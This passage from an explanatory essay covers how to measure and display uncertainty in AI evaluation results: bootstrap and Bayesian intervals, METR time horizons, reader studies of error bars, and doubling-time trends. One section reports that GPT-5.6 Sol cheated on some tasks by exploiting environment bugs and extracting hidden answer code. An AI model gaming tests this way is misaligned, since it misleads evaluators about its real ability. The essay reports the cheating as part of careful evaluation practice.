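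Separate intervals for two AI systems can also overstate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Systems tested on the same tasks tend to do badly on the same ones, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points if the scores are uncorrelated, but 3 points if their correlation is 0.5. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. METR resamples separately for each system, so its published intervals do not show how precisely it has measured the gap between two systems.

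### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimates all the levels together instead of resampling them. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that Miller's formulas need roughly 20 to 30 results per group, which expensive tests of AI agents often can't provide. Their fitted models estimate each group's pass rate and how much groups differ. When a group has few results, the models pull its estimate towards the average of similar groups.

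The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the fitted model and its priors (starting assumptions) are right. The analyst must choose the priors, and Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating them openly lets others criticise them.

HiBayES analyzed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimated accuracy at 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers together would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES instead put overall performance midway between the two subjects, with an interval wide enough to span both. A wide interval suits a claim about general ability, since two subjects provide little evidence about a third. With so few subjects, the interval's width also depends heavily on the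 priors.

Luettgau and colleagues also treat two AI systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with little data. A system tested on only five questions may have an interval so wide that it contains almost any other system's, and the two would then count as equivalent even though there is too little evidence to tell whether they differ.

They also ran four AI systems on GAIA, a test of AI assistants, with only ten repeats per task. A later paper that uses the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares ordinary intervals, two kinds of bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap estimates. This helps when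 each run is expensive, but a strong prior can make an estimate stable even if it is inaccurate.

### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

All of these methods start from a table of passes and failures, and they treat the table as correct. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, that differ only in how METR scored runs in which it detected cheating:

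| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had tested with the same setup.

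The other two estimates both fall outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR could not have learned this from the bootstrap, which applied the same scoring rule to every resample.

Each rule can be defended, but they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system completes a task within the rules. This may understate its ability, since a system that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the system passes by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, comes from a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours.

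METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

Scores can also be wrong without any cheating. Many evaluations use a language model as an AI judge to grade outputs, and its mistakes may favour one answer. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 1,000 transcripts as harmful, which gives a usual 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. People then read a random 100 of those transcripts and flag 13, while the judge had flagged only nine of the same 100. Adding the four-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 14%, outside the original interval. Having the judge grade more transcripts would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the judge's bias.

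This correction is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends for AI judges. The corrected interval also includes the uncertainty from having only 100 human labels. The correction is still needed when the judge and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding from uncorrected scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", and this held for many measures of agreement.

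### Public tasks and noisy task lengths

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so an AI system may have been trained on them. When Barry excluded them in METR's March 2026 post, most systems' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the fall came from the five eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 50 to 100 percentage points on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few long tasks can affect the result.

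The bootstrap partly covers that explanation, because some resamples leave out some of the RE-Bench tasks by chance. It does not cover training on public tasks, which would raise the scores on those tasks in every resample.

The bootstrap also treats each task's human working time as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that the factor is four for lengths estimated by METR's staff. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, since an upward error helps put a task in that group. An AI system that passes a 12-hour task labelled as 20 hours gets too much credit. Noise in the times also tends to lower the 80% horizon, because failing a long task labelled as short looks like failing an easy one.

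Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to estimate the effect. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much noise the task lengths already contain.
2. Add more noise, refit the curve and record the horizon. Barry made 200 data sets at each noise level.
3. Fit a trend showing how the horizon changes as noise increases.
4. Extend the trend backwards to zero noise.

Correcting for noise lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The fitted trend implies that adding as much noise as the data already contained would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 19. Individual simulations with roughly that much added noise ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. After the correction, four different curves gave horizons between 6 hours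 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, which suggests that noise causes some of the disagreement between curves.

SIMEX depends on extrapolation, so Barry also tried a simpler check. He capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent systems' horizons by only 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't account for all the long horizons. Noise had made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5.

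### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The program that connects an AI system to a test, often called a harness, can affect the score as much as the AI system does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The Standard harness treats all AI systems alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for Astra.

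| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column, but they come from different reasoning settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no extra reasoning than it did in the Standard harness at any setting.

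Repeating the test in one harness could show how much the score varies by chance, but not what the score would be in the other harness. According to the ARC Prize post, the Standard harness compares AI systems under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a system does with its developer's own tools.

### Separate estimates instead of one wide bar

A single bar covering every choice would hide how each choice affects the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would run from 5 to 11,400 hours without showing that much of that range comes from how cheating is scored. For Astra, a bar from 63% to 100% would suggest that 80% was a plausible score, although no setting in either harness gave a score between 63% and 96%. A probability interval also makes little sense here, because the evaluator chose the harness rather than drawing it at random.

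It is better to print each estimate on its own line, with its own interval and a label that states what changed. Opus 4.6's horizon could appear like this:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks, standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for noisy task lengths (exploratory) | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment (exploratory) | 5 h 20 min |

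The last line shows the combined effect of two changes, which readers could not reliably work out from the separate results. Barry calculated only point estimates for the adjusted horizons, so a published table should include a note that their intervals are missing.

The interval could eventually include noise in task lengths, since each task has a true average length that METR has measured imperfectly. Barry hopes to try this with a Bayesian model. The central estimate should also change, not just the width of the bar, because the noise probably inflates estimates of long horizons.

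One objection to giving several estimates is that readers can pick the one they like, as happened with Astra. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

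Publishing only one estimate would not have prevented the dispute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. If ARC Prize had published only the Standard score for Astra, OpenAI could still have promoted its own score, and readers would have found it harder to compare the two. Publishing only one estimate also lets the evaluator choose whichever one it prefers.

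An evaluator can limit this by naming one main estimate before seeing the results. METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour estimate to make GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker. The report should show alternatives beside the main estimate if a competent critic might prefer them and they noticeably change the answer. Alternatives with little effect can go in an appendix, such as dropping METR's very short tasks, which changes horizons by less than 10%.

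The label also has to stay with the number when people copy it. Writing "99.9% (Provider Adapter)" makes a careless comparison with a Standard score less likely than writing "99.9%" and explaining it several paragraphs away. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "over 270 hours" needs the words "beyond the range of the tests" next to it, or readers may give it the same weight as 11.3.

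## What do readers take from bars, intervals and individual points?

Experiments show that many readers mistake the confidence interval around an average for the range in which individual results fall. These readers then see a small difference between two groups as a difference between nearly all their members. This can happen even when an evaluator calculates the interval correctly and labels it.

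### Renting a better boulder

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, measured this mistake by asking people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine competing against an equally skilled opponent at sliding a boulder across ice. The winner would get 250 "Ice Dollars". Before the contest, participants could rent a special boulder that tends to slide farther.

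The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, each with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The special boulder therefore wins only 57% of contests. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, renting the special boulder is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50), or 17.5 Ice Dollars.

Every participant saw a chart with a dot at each boulder's average and a vertical bar through the dot. For some participants, the bar was a 95% confidence interval based on 1,000 slides and extended about one metre above and below the dot. For the others, it was a 95% prediction interval and extended 30 metres each way.

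The analysis covers 1,743 people. Hofman and colleagues had dropped about a quarter of the original sample for failing to state that two standard boulders give a 50% chance of winning, but keeping them gave similar results. People who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and put their chance of winning at 86%, compared with 50 Ice Dollars and 67% for people who saw prediction intervals. Many in the first group had probably read the bars as showing that single slides stay within a metre of the average, in which case the special boulder would win almost every time.

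When a fuller caption described both kinds of interval, the average offers were 72 and 54 Ice Dollars, so the gap shrank from 30 to 18.

Readers could misread these averages in the same way as the boulder results. The gap of 30 Ice Dollars was 0.57 standard deviations of the individual offers. If the offers followed a bell curve, a random person from the first group would outbid a random person from the second only about 66% of the time. For this reason, Hofman and colleagues plot their own results twice, once with standard errors and once with standard deviations.

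Their second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two displays:

| Display | How to draw it | Average offer (Ice Dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Bar of 1.96 standard errors above and below each average; axis from 99 to 105 metres | 88 |
| Confidence interval, wider axis | The same bars; axis from 70 to 130 metres | 70 |
| Prediction interval | Bar of 1.96 standard deviations above and below each average; axis from 70 to 130 metres | 52 |
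| Animated outcomes | Each frame shows one random slide per boulder, at 2.5 frames a second | 49 |

Every group offered far more than 17.5, so error bars can't be the whole explanation. People chose their offer on a slider that started at 250, which may have pulled all the offers up. The starting point can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone used the same slider.

Other participants saw a special boulder that averaged 116 metres, which wins 76% of contests and is worth 65 Ice Dollars. People who saw prediction intervals or animations estimated both values fairly accurately, while those who saw confidence intervals still overestimated both. On average, the confidence-interval group rated this boulder's chance of winning only 3 percentage points higher than the weaker boulder's, compared with 10 points in the prediction-interval and animation groups. This was partly because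 many people in the confidence-interval group had already answered close to 100% for the weaker boulder.

Participants also placed 100 virtual balls along a scale to show where 100 slides would land. Every group centred the balls on roughly the right distance. But for the weaker boulder, seeing confidence intervals, on either axis, led people to spread the balls too narrowly, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres. The other groups spread them slightly too widely, with a standard deviation of about 17.5 metres.

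### Experts and error bars

Trained readers have this problem too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings with the uncertainty of the average, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the average significantly overestimated the effects of treatments. Showing both led to more accurate judgements and, on average, left people's other impressions of the results unchanged.

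Readers make a different error when they compare two intervals. Suppose two AI systems, X and Y, each attempt 1,000 unrelated tasks. X passes 60% and Y passes 65%, with 95% intervals of 57% to 63% and 62% to 68%. The 5-point difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because its standard error is only about 2.2 points. Many readers would still conclude that the difference could easily be chance, because the intervals overlap. Intervals that don't overlap do show a significant difference, but a difference can also be significant when they overlap.

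Belia and colleagues (2005) asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to position error bars on a chart. Most did not understand how overlap between the bars relates to significance, according to a summary by Hofman and colleagues. Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2018) note in *Imagining Replications* that many scientists also wrongly expect the average from a repeat experiment to land inside the original 95% interval 95% of the time. The true figure is about 83% for a repeat of the same size, because the repeat has its own sampling error.

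Readers sometimes can't tell which interval an error bar shows. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. With 100 observations, a standard deviation bar is ten times as long as a standard error bar.

### Filled bars, dots and single cases

When a result is drawn as a filled bar, viewers tend to judge values inside the bar as more likely than values equally far above its top. If a bar ends at 60%, a true rate of 58% seems more plausible than one of 62%, even when the error bar is symmetric. Hofman and colleagues used dots in their own experiments to avoid this "within-the-bar bias", citing Newman and Scholl (2012) and Correll and Gleicher (2014). Evaluators can plot pass rates as dots too, with no downside.

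A quantile dotplot replaces the error bar with dots that a reader can count. To draw one for a time horizon, an evaluator could sort METR's 10,000 bootstrap estimates and keep every 500th, starting with the 250th. Each of the 20 values kept represents a 5% chance. The evaluator then plots each value as a dot along a horizontal axis, stacking dots that fall close together. If four of the 20 dots lie beyond eight hours, the bootstrap estimate of the chance that the horizon is longer than eight hours is about 20%.

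In the experiment by Hullman and colleagues, people who saw 20 discrete outcomes remembered the uncertainty of a result better than people who saw a smooth curve, but were not necessarily better at estimating the uncertainty of a new study. Asking people to sketch their own prediction and then showing them the right answer did help with new studies.

*Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* tested several displays, including quantile dotplots, on clinicians making decisions about fictional patients. Most clinicians read the displays accurately, but individuals varied widely, and some misreadings added more than a month to a patient's expected wait. An average result can therefore hide a minority of readers who make large errors.

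Readers may also mistake the dots in a dotplot of a time horizon for individual tasks or runs, when they are 20 possible values of one estimate. These experiments did not examine that risk. The label would have to explain what the dots are, and the boulder captions suggest that a label will not be enough for every reader.

Animated outcomes avoid that confusion because each frame shows individual results. The viewer watches for a while and notes how often one group beats the other. An earlier study found that people made this judgement more accurately with animation than with prediction intervals, but Hofman and colleagues found no significant difference. They suspect that their easy first question, about two standard boulders, stopped people from giving answers in the wrong direction. The advantage of one display over another may therefore depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

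Showing individual cases can also mislead readers when there are few of them. *Recording and communicating uncertainty in science* reviews research on hurricane forecasts that compared summary displays with charts of many possible storm paths. Non-experts understood the uncertainty better from the separate paths, but they gave too much weight to a single path that crossed a place they cared about, especially when the chart showed nine paths rather than 33. Readers of a plot of six long tasks could similarly give too much weight to one surprising success.

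A quoted transcript may influence readers even more, because it works like an anecdote. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports that stories about single patients sway medical choices even when people also have the statistics. A safety report that quotes one alarming run should state beside it how many runs the evaluators examined and how many were similar. These counts will probably not cancel the story's effect, but readers cannot correct for it without them.

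### Why authors leave uncertainty out

Readers can misread intervals in many ways, so an author might decide to print none, and most do. In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) examined 612 charts from 121 articles that six organisations, including *The Economist*, the OECD and the Pew Foundation, published online in February 2019. In 449 of these charts, readers were meant to draw wider conclusions from the data. Only 14 of those (3%) showed uncertainty, either with something like an interval or by plotting the raw data.

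To find out why, she surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers and journalists. About three quarters of those surveyed had shown uncertainty at least once in the past year, but only a quarter did so in half or more of their charts. Nearly half had meant to include it in some chart and then left it out. They gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

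| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Share of 85 respondents |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 62% |
| No access to the uncertainty information | 47% |
| Not knowing how to calculate it | 26% |
| Not wanting to make the data seem questionable | 17% |

In the interviews, many authors also thought of a chart as a message that they or their collaborating scientists had already checked, so readers no longer needed to consider the uncertainty. One journalist said that part of the job was making sure a finding was solid enough not to need an interval. Another said, sarcastically, that their newsroom shows uncertainty only "when we want to conclude the opposite". One survey respondent admitted leaving out the uncertainty because it was too big.

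Hullman argues that readers still judge uncertainty when a chart leaves out the interval. They compare the chart with an imagined range of charts that chance might have produced, and without guidance each reader imagines a different range. Someone who sees only "60%" and "65%" for systems X and Y might picture a test of 1,000 tasks, where the gap is significant, or one of 50, where it would mean almost nothing. Showing an interval removes some of that guesswork. Hullman makes this argument instead of calling omission immoral because she doubts that a moral argument would persuade people with practical worries.

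Hullman argues from logic, and the boulder experiments expose a gap in her argument. Confidence intervals may well make readers agree more, but many of the people who saw them wrongly agreed that the chance of winning was near 100%. Hullman herself warns that readers may not infer the author's assumptions correctly from an interval. The experiments don't support leaving intervals out, because no group saw averages without any bars, but they do support adding the variation in outcomes.

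The survey's reasons for leaving out uncertainty apply unevenly to AI evaluators. The second most common reason was lack of access to the necessary information. Evaluators can't claim this because they hold the runs, but journalists can if the report leaves the interval out. The standard methods are also well documented. Zhang and colleagues' results give little support to the fear that showing uncertainty makes data look doubtful, since showing both kinds left readers' other impressions unchanged on average.

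Confusion is the most serious worry, but the interviews suggest that better wording could reduce it. A journalist told Hullman that they most wanted better ways to put uncertainty into words. An evaluator could, for example, include a sentence stating how many tasks near the horizon GPT-5 always passed and how many it always failed, which reporters could copy without redrawing a chart.

Hullman recruited her survey sample through Twitter, and people who care about uncertainty were probably more likely to answer. The percentages may therefore overstate how much chart authors as a whole care about uncertainty.

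### What changes when the outcome is pass or fail?

The boulder results do not transfer directly to AI evaluations, where a single run can only pass or fail. A prediction interval for one slide is informative because a slide can go any distance, but an interval that covers both pass and fail is useless.

The variation reappears when the chart covers several tasks. Suppose again that systems X and Y have pass rates of 60% and 65%. On their next 20 unrelated tasks, X would probably pass between 8 and 16 and Y between 9 and 17, each with a probability of about 96%. These ranges mostly overlap and are far wider than the confidence intervals for the two rates. If both systems try the same task and their results are independent, Y passes and X fails 26% of the time, X passes and Y fails 21% of the time, and they tie the other 53%. Real systems tend to pass the same tasks, so ties would be more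 common. Someone who needs one task done therefore has little reason to prefer Y, even though its average is reliably higher.

Hofman and colleagues chose their measures for people making decisions about their own single outcome, and note that policy makers may care more about the average over a large group. If millions of people use X or Y, a difference of 5 points means many thousands of extra failures, so a confidence interval for each rate is the right thing to show. A report for both kinds of reader needs both displays and has to state which question each one is meant for.

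One advantage of pass or fail results is that people seem to find two categories easy to understand. *Visual data*, an article on clinical trials, cites a study in which 531 physicians from eight countries understood continuous outcomes best when the results were split into two categories. But the result depends on where the threshold lies, as it does with METR's graded tasks.

The closest evidence for counts of passes and failures comes from research on causal illusions, in which people believe one thing causes another although the data show no connection. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to present such data. Participants had weaker illusions when they saw a table filled with icons or a frequency tree (which splits a total into branches and prints the count on each) than when they saw a numeric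 table or one case at a time.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new safeguard reduces harmful outputs, and 10% of outputs are harmful both with and without it. A frequency tree of 200 requests would show 15 harmful outputs among the 150 requests with the safeguard and 5 among the 50 without it. Someone who reads the transcripts one by one would see the safeguard followed by a harmless output 135 times, and might well credit the safeguard. This suggests, by inference from a different setting, that reading transcripts is a poor way to estimate an effect, though it is useful for finding out why runs fail.

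No published experiment appears to have tested how well officials or journalists understand AI evaluation results presented in different formats, and no study seems to have tested how anyone reads a time horizon. Medical researchers have faced a similar gap. *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials* recommends charts that a group consisting mainly of statisticians chose by consensus, with feedback from clinicians but none from patients. This advice is reasonable, but it reflects what experts prefer, and the experiments above show that experts also misread charts.

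Researchers could test this directly by showing officials GPT-5's horizon in one of three ways: alone, with its confidence interval, or with the interval and the success rates on individual tasks. They could then ask how likely GPT-5 is to finish a given two-hour task, and whether a second attempt after a failure is likely to help. The test would be inexpensive, and METR's runs already contain the correct answers. Judging by the boulder results, the group shown the interval without the task success rates would probably be too confident, but the definition of the horizon may confuse people so much that the choice of display hardly matters.

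### When a machine reads the chart

Many readers now ask an AI system to read a report for them, and AI systems can misread charts too. Couch and Altman (2025) describe a test called bluffbench in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*. Both work at Posit, a data-analysis software company, and were building assistants that write code to plot data and then interpret the plots.

In one test, Couch and Altman secretly altered a well-known data set about cars by subtracting each car's horsepower from the highest horsepower in the set. The most powerful car appeared at zero, and the plot showed fuel efficiency rising with horsepower. They asked three AI systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plot the data and describe what they saw. In the answers they quote, all three systems reported that efficiency falls as horsepower rises, which is true of real cars but isn't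 what the plot showed. Couch and Altman made 11 such data sets, ran each system three times on each, and found that the systems often missed the change.

Famous data sets make this test unusually hard, because the originals probably appeared many times in the systems' training data. A second set of 13 used unfamiliar data whose labels merely suggested a relationship. In one, exam scores had almost no connection with hours of study, except for a cluster of very high scores at 20 to 25 hours a week. The systems did better here, but Couch and Altman put the odds of spotting such an anomaly at about 50/50. Claude Sonnet 4.5's quoted answer was half right, since it identified the cluster but also reported that more study went with slightly better scores on average. Telling the systems to look at the plot and ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

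The test had no human comparison group, so the claim that a typical data scientist would do better is Couch and Altman's judgement. Newer systems have replaced all three since November 2025 and may do better. The tests did not include charts from AI evaluations.

Still, readers bring the same kind of strong expectations to evaluation charts. They expect success to fall steadily as tasks get longer, so an AI system might describe that pattern and leave out the flat stretch in METR's data. It might also miss a bar whose height doesn't match its label, as on OpenAI's GPT-5 slides.

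Evaluators can reduce the risk by stating any important misfit in a sentence and printing the plotted numbers in a table. Publishing the data file also helps but isn't enough, since the systems in bluffbench had drawn their plots from the data themselves. Someone using an AI system to read a report can ask it to calculate the residuals from the published numbers, which doesn't depend on how well it reads the plot.

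## How should a trend across successive AI systems be shown?

People who cite METR's chart usually cite its trend line rather than individual points. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI system's runs to estimate its 50% time horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons against release date. This second fit uses about a dozen horizon estimates, each with its own error, and its slope gives the doubling time.

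### From slope to doubling time

The line has the form

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

where b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. With natural logarithms it is ln 2 / b. A doubling time of 88.6 days corresponds to a slope of 0.0113 doublings a day, or about 4.1 a year.

A doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope, so its interval is lopsided. A slope of 2 ± 0.5 doublings a year gives a doubling time of 6 months, with an interval from 4.8 to 8 months. If the slope's interval extends close to zero, the upper limit of the doubling time becomes very large.

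*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies this method to METR's 80% horizons from 2019 to 2025 and finds a doubling time of 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. The interval comes from the straight-line fit alone, which treats every horizon as exact. Errors that differ from one system to the next still widen the interval, because they scatter the points around the line, but errors that all the systems share do not.

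Suppose two AI systems came out a year apart, with horizons of 1 hour and 4 hours, which implies a doubling time of 6 months. An unusually hard set of tasks might halve both horizons, but the doubling time would still be 6 months. If the two errors were unrelated, the first horizon might be doubled and the second halved, so both would be measured at 2 hours and show no growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in METR's horizons are highly correlated, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon. A shared error can still change the slope. For example, if only the long tasks are unusually hard, the strong systems' horizons will be lowered but the weak systems' won't.

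An analyst can extend the bootstrap to the trend line to include the uncertainty from both the success curves and the trend. Each round resamples the tasks, uses the same sample for every AI system, and refits all the success curves and then the trend. Using the same sample preserves the errors that the systems share. The spread of the resulting doubling times gives the interval.

In their revised paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons double every 207 days, with a bootstrap interval of 166 to 240 days. The bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but not AI systems, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from which systems companies happened to release and METR happened to measure. The paper's sensitivity chart shows that uncertainty in a separate row.

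*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning, also accounts for error in its estimated task lengths. It estimates that these time horizons double every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Allowing the error to differ between tasks shorter and longer than a minute barely changes the result, which becomes 368 days with an interval of 169 to 720. R² is 0.84 in both cases, so a line can account for most of the variation even when the upper end of the interval for the doubling time is about four times the lower end.

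### What the logarithmic axis hides

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and 16 hours is nearly 15 doublings longer. On a logarithmic chart covering that range, a twofold error takes up only a fifteenth of the height. The January interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, looks modest because it takes up about a seventh of the height, even though its upper end is more than four times its lower end.

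A linear axis hides differences among the earlier systems. If it ends at 16 hours, the 110-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o3 sits at 11% of the height, and GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes is indistinguishable from zero. Growth also appears to surge in the last year or so, as exponential growth does on a linear axis wherever the chart ends. Kwa and colleagues print the same horizons on both kinds of axis. The logarithmic version is the better main chart, provided its axis is labelled in minutes and hours, because it shows a constant doubling time as a straight line.

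Equal steps on the time-horizon axis do not mean equal gains in ability or usefulness. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows this for ability. As for usefulness, one of METR's researchers guesses in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* that doubling the horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by only about 1.2 times, since people would intervene half as often but each intervention would take longer.

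### Three start dates, three forecasts

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, which differ in how far back the line starts. For an AI system with a 5-hour horizon, roughly where Opus 4.5 stood, the horizon one year later is 5 × 2^(365/D) hours, where D is the doubling time in days:

| Line starts | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
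| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 87 hours |

The first forecast is a little over two working days, and the last is more than two working weeks. For the line that starts in 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the forecast between 24 and 53 hours. The other two forecasts fall outside that range, so the choice of start date matters more here than the sampling error METR reports.

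Differences between fitted trends grow the further the trends are extrapolated. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the horizon starts at 39 minutes, the figure for OpenAI's o1, doubles every 218 days, and reaches one working month (167 hours) in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by only 0.6 years, but a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

None of the three lines is simply the correct one. The longest has the most data, but METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its new task suite, so their values come from the old one. A METR post on the limits of time horizons argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. A line through GPT-2 and o3 alone would give a doubling time of about 165 days if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and about 203 days if it was 3 seconds. The difference should be smaller for a line through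 all the systems.

Trend lines fitted to shorter periods depend more on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the line steeper. The new 131-day figure is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

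An error in the newest horizons also affects a short trend line more than a long one. Most of METR's longest tasks have estimated rather than measured human times, and one of its researchers has warned that a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the newest horizons were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would raise the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to about 101, but the one since 2019 only from 196 to about 213, according to a rough calculation from the end points alone. The January table also predates the regularization fix, which METR says lowers recent systems' horizons by at most 20%. By the same rough method, a 20% reduction would raise the 89 days to about 92.

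Choosing a start date because the line looks steeper after it can mislead readers, since some of the many possible start dates will give a steep slope by chance. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier systems from 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in the trend for those years. They recommended a change-point analysis, which fits a line that may bend at one date and tests whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. The test has to account for the number of dates searched.

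The January update strengthened support for the faster trend because it included newer systems and showed the same direction. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, notes that only six points had supported METR's earlier suggestion and calls the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update. Its author still expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Readers can therefore accept the slope since 2024 as a description of the past without assuming it will continue.

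A small second chart could show the doubling time estimated from each reasonable start date, with its interval and the number of systems used. Readers could then see whether the estimate stays near 89 days across these dates or depends on choosing a favourable one.

### Which AI systems count

METR fits its trend to systems that were at the frontier when they came out. This suits a question about the best available AI system, but measurement error can make a chart of records rise even without progress. Suppose ten equally capable systems came out one after another, and each measured horizon included some random error. On average, about three of them would set a record, counting the first, and each record would be higher than the last.

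Errors of about a factor of two cannot produce a rise of more than twelve doublings, so this effect does not explain METR's long-run trend. It matters more for short-run trends, where a single overestimate can set a record and keep the next few systems off the line.

METR also chooses which systems to test. The January update re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier systems, partly because some of the others were no longer available and some had been far from the frontier. METR warns that its results page is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and the May 2026 version lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no measured horizon. An unmeasured system could have set a new record or fallen short of expectations. The chart can use grey points for tested systems that are excluded from the trend line, as an appendix to the paper by Kwa and colleagues does, and mark each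 untested system with a tick at its release date.

### Lines, hyperbolas and gentler bends

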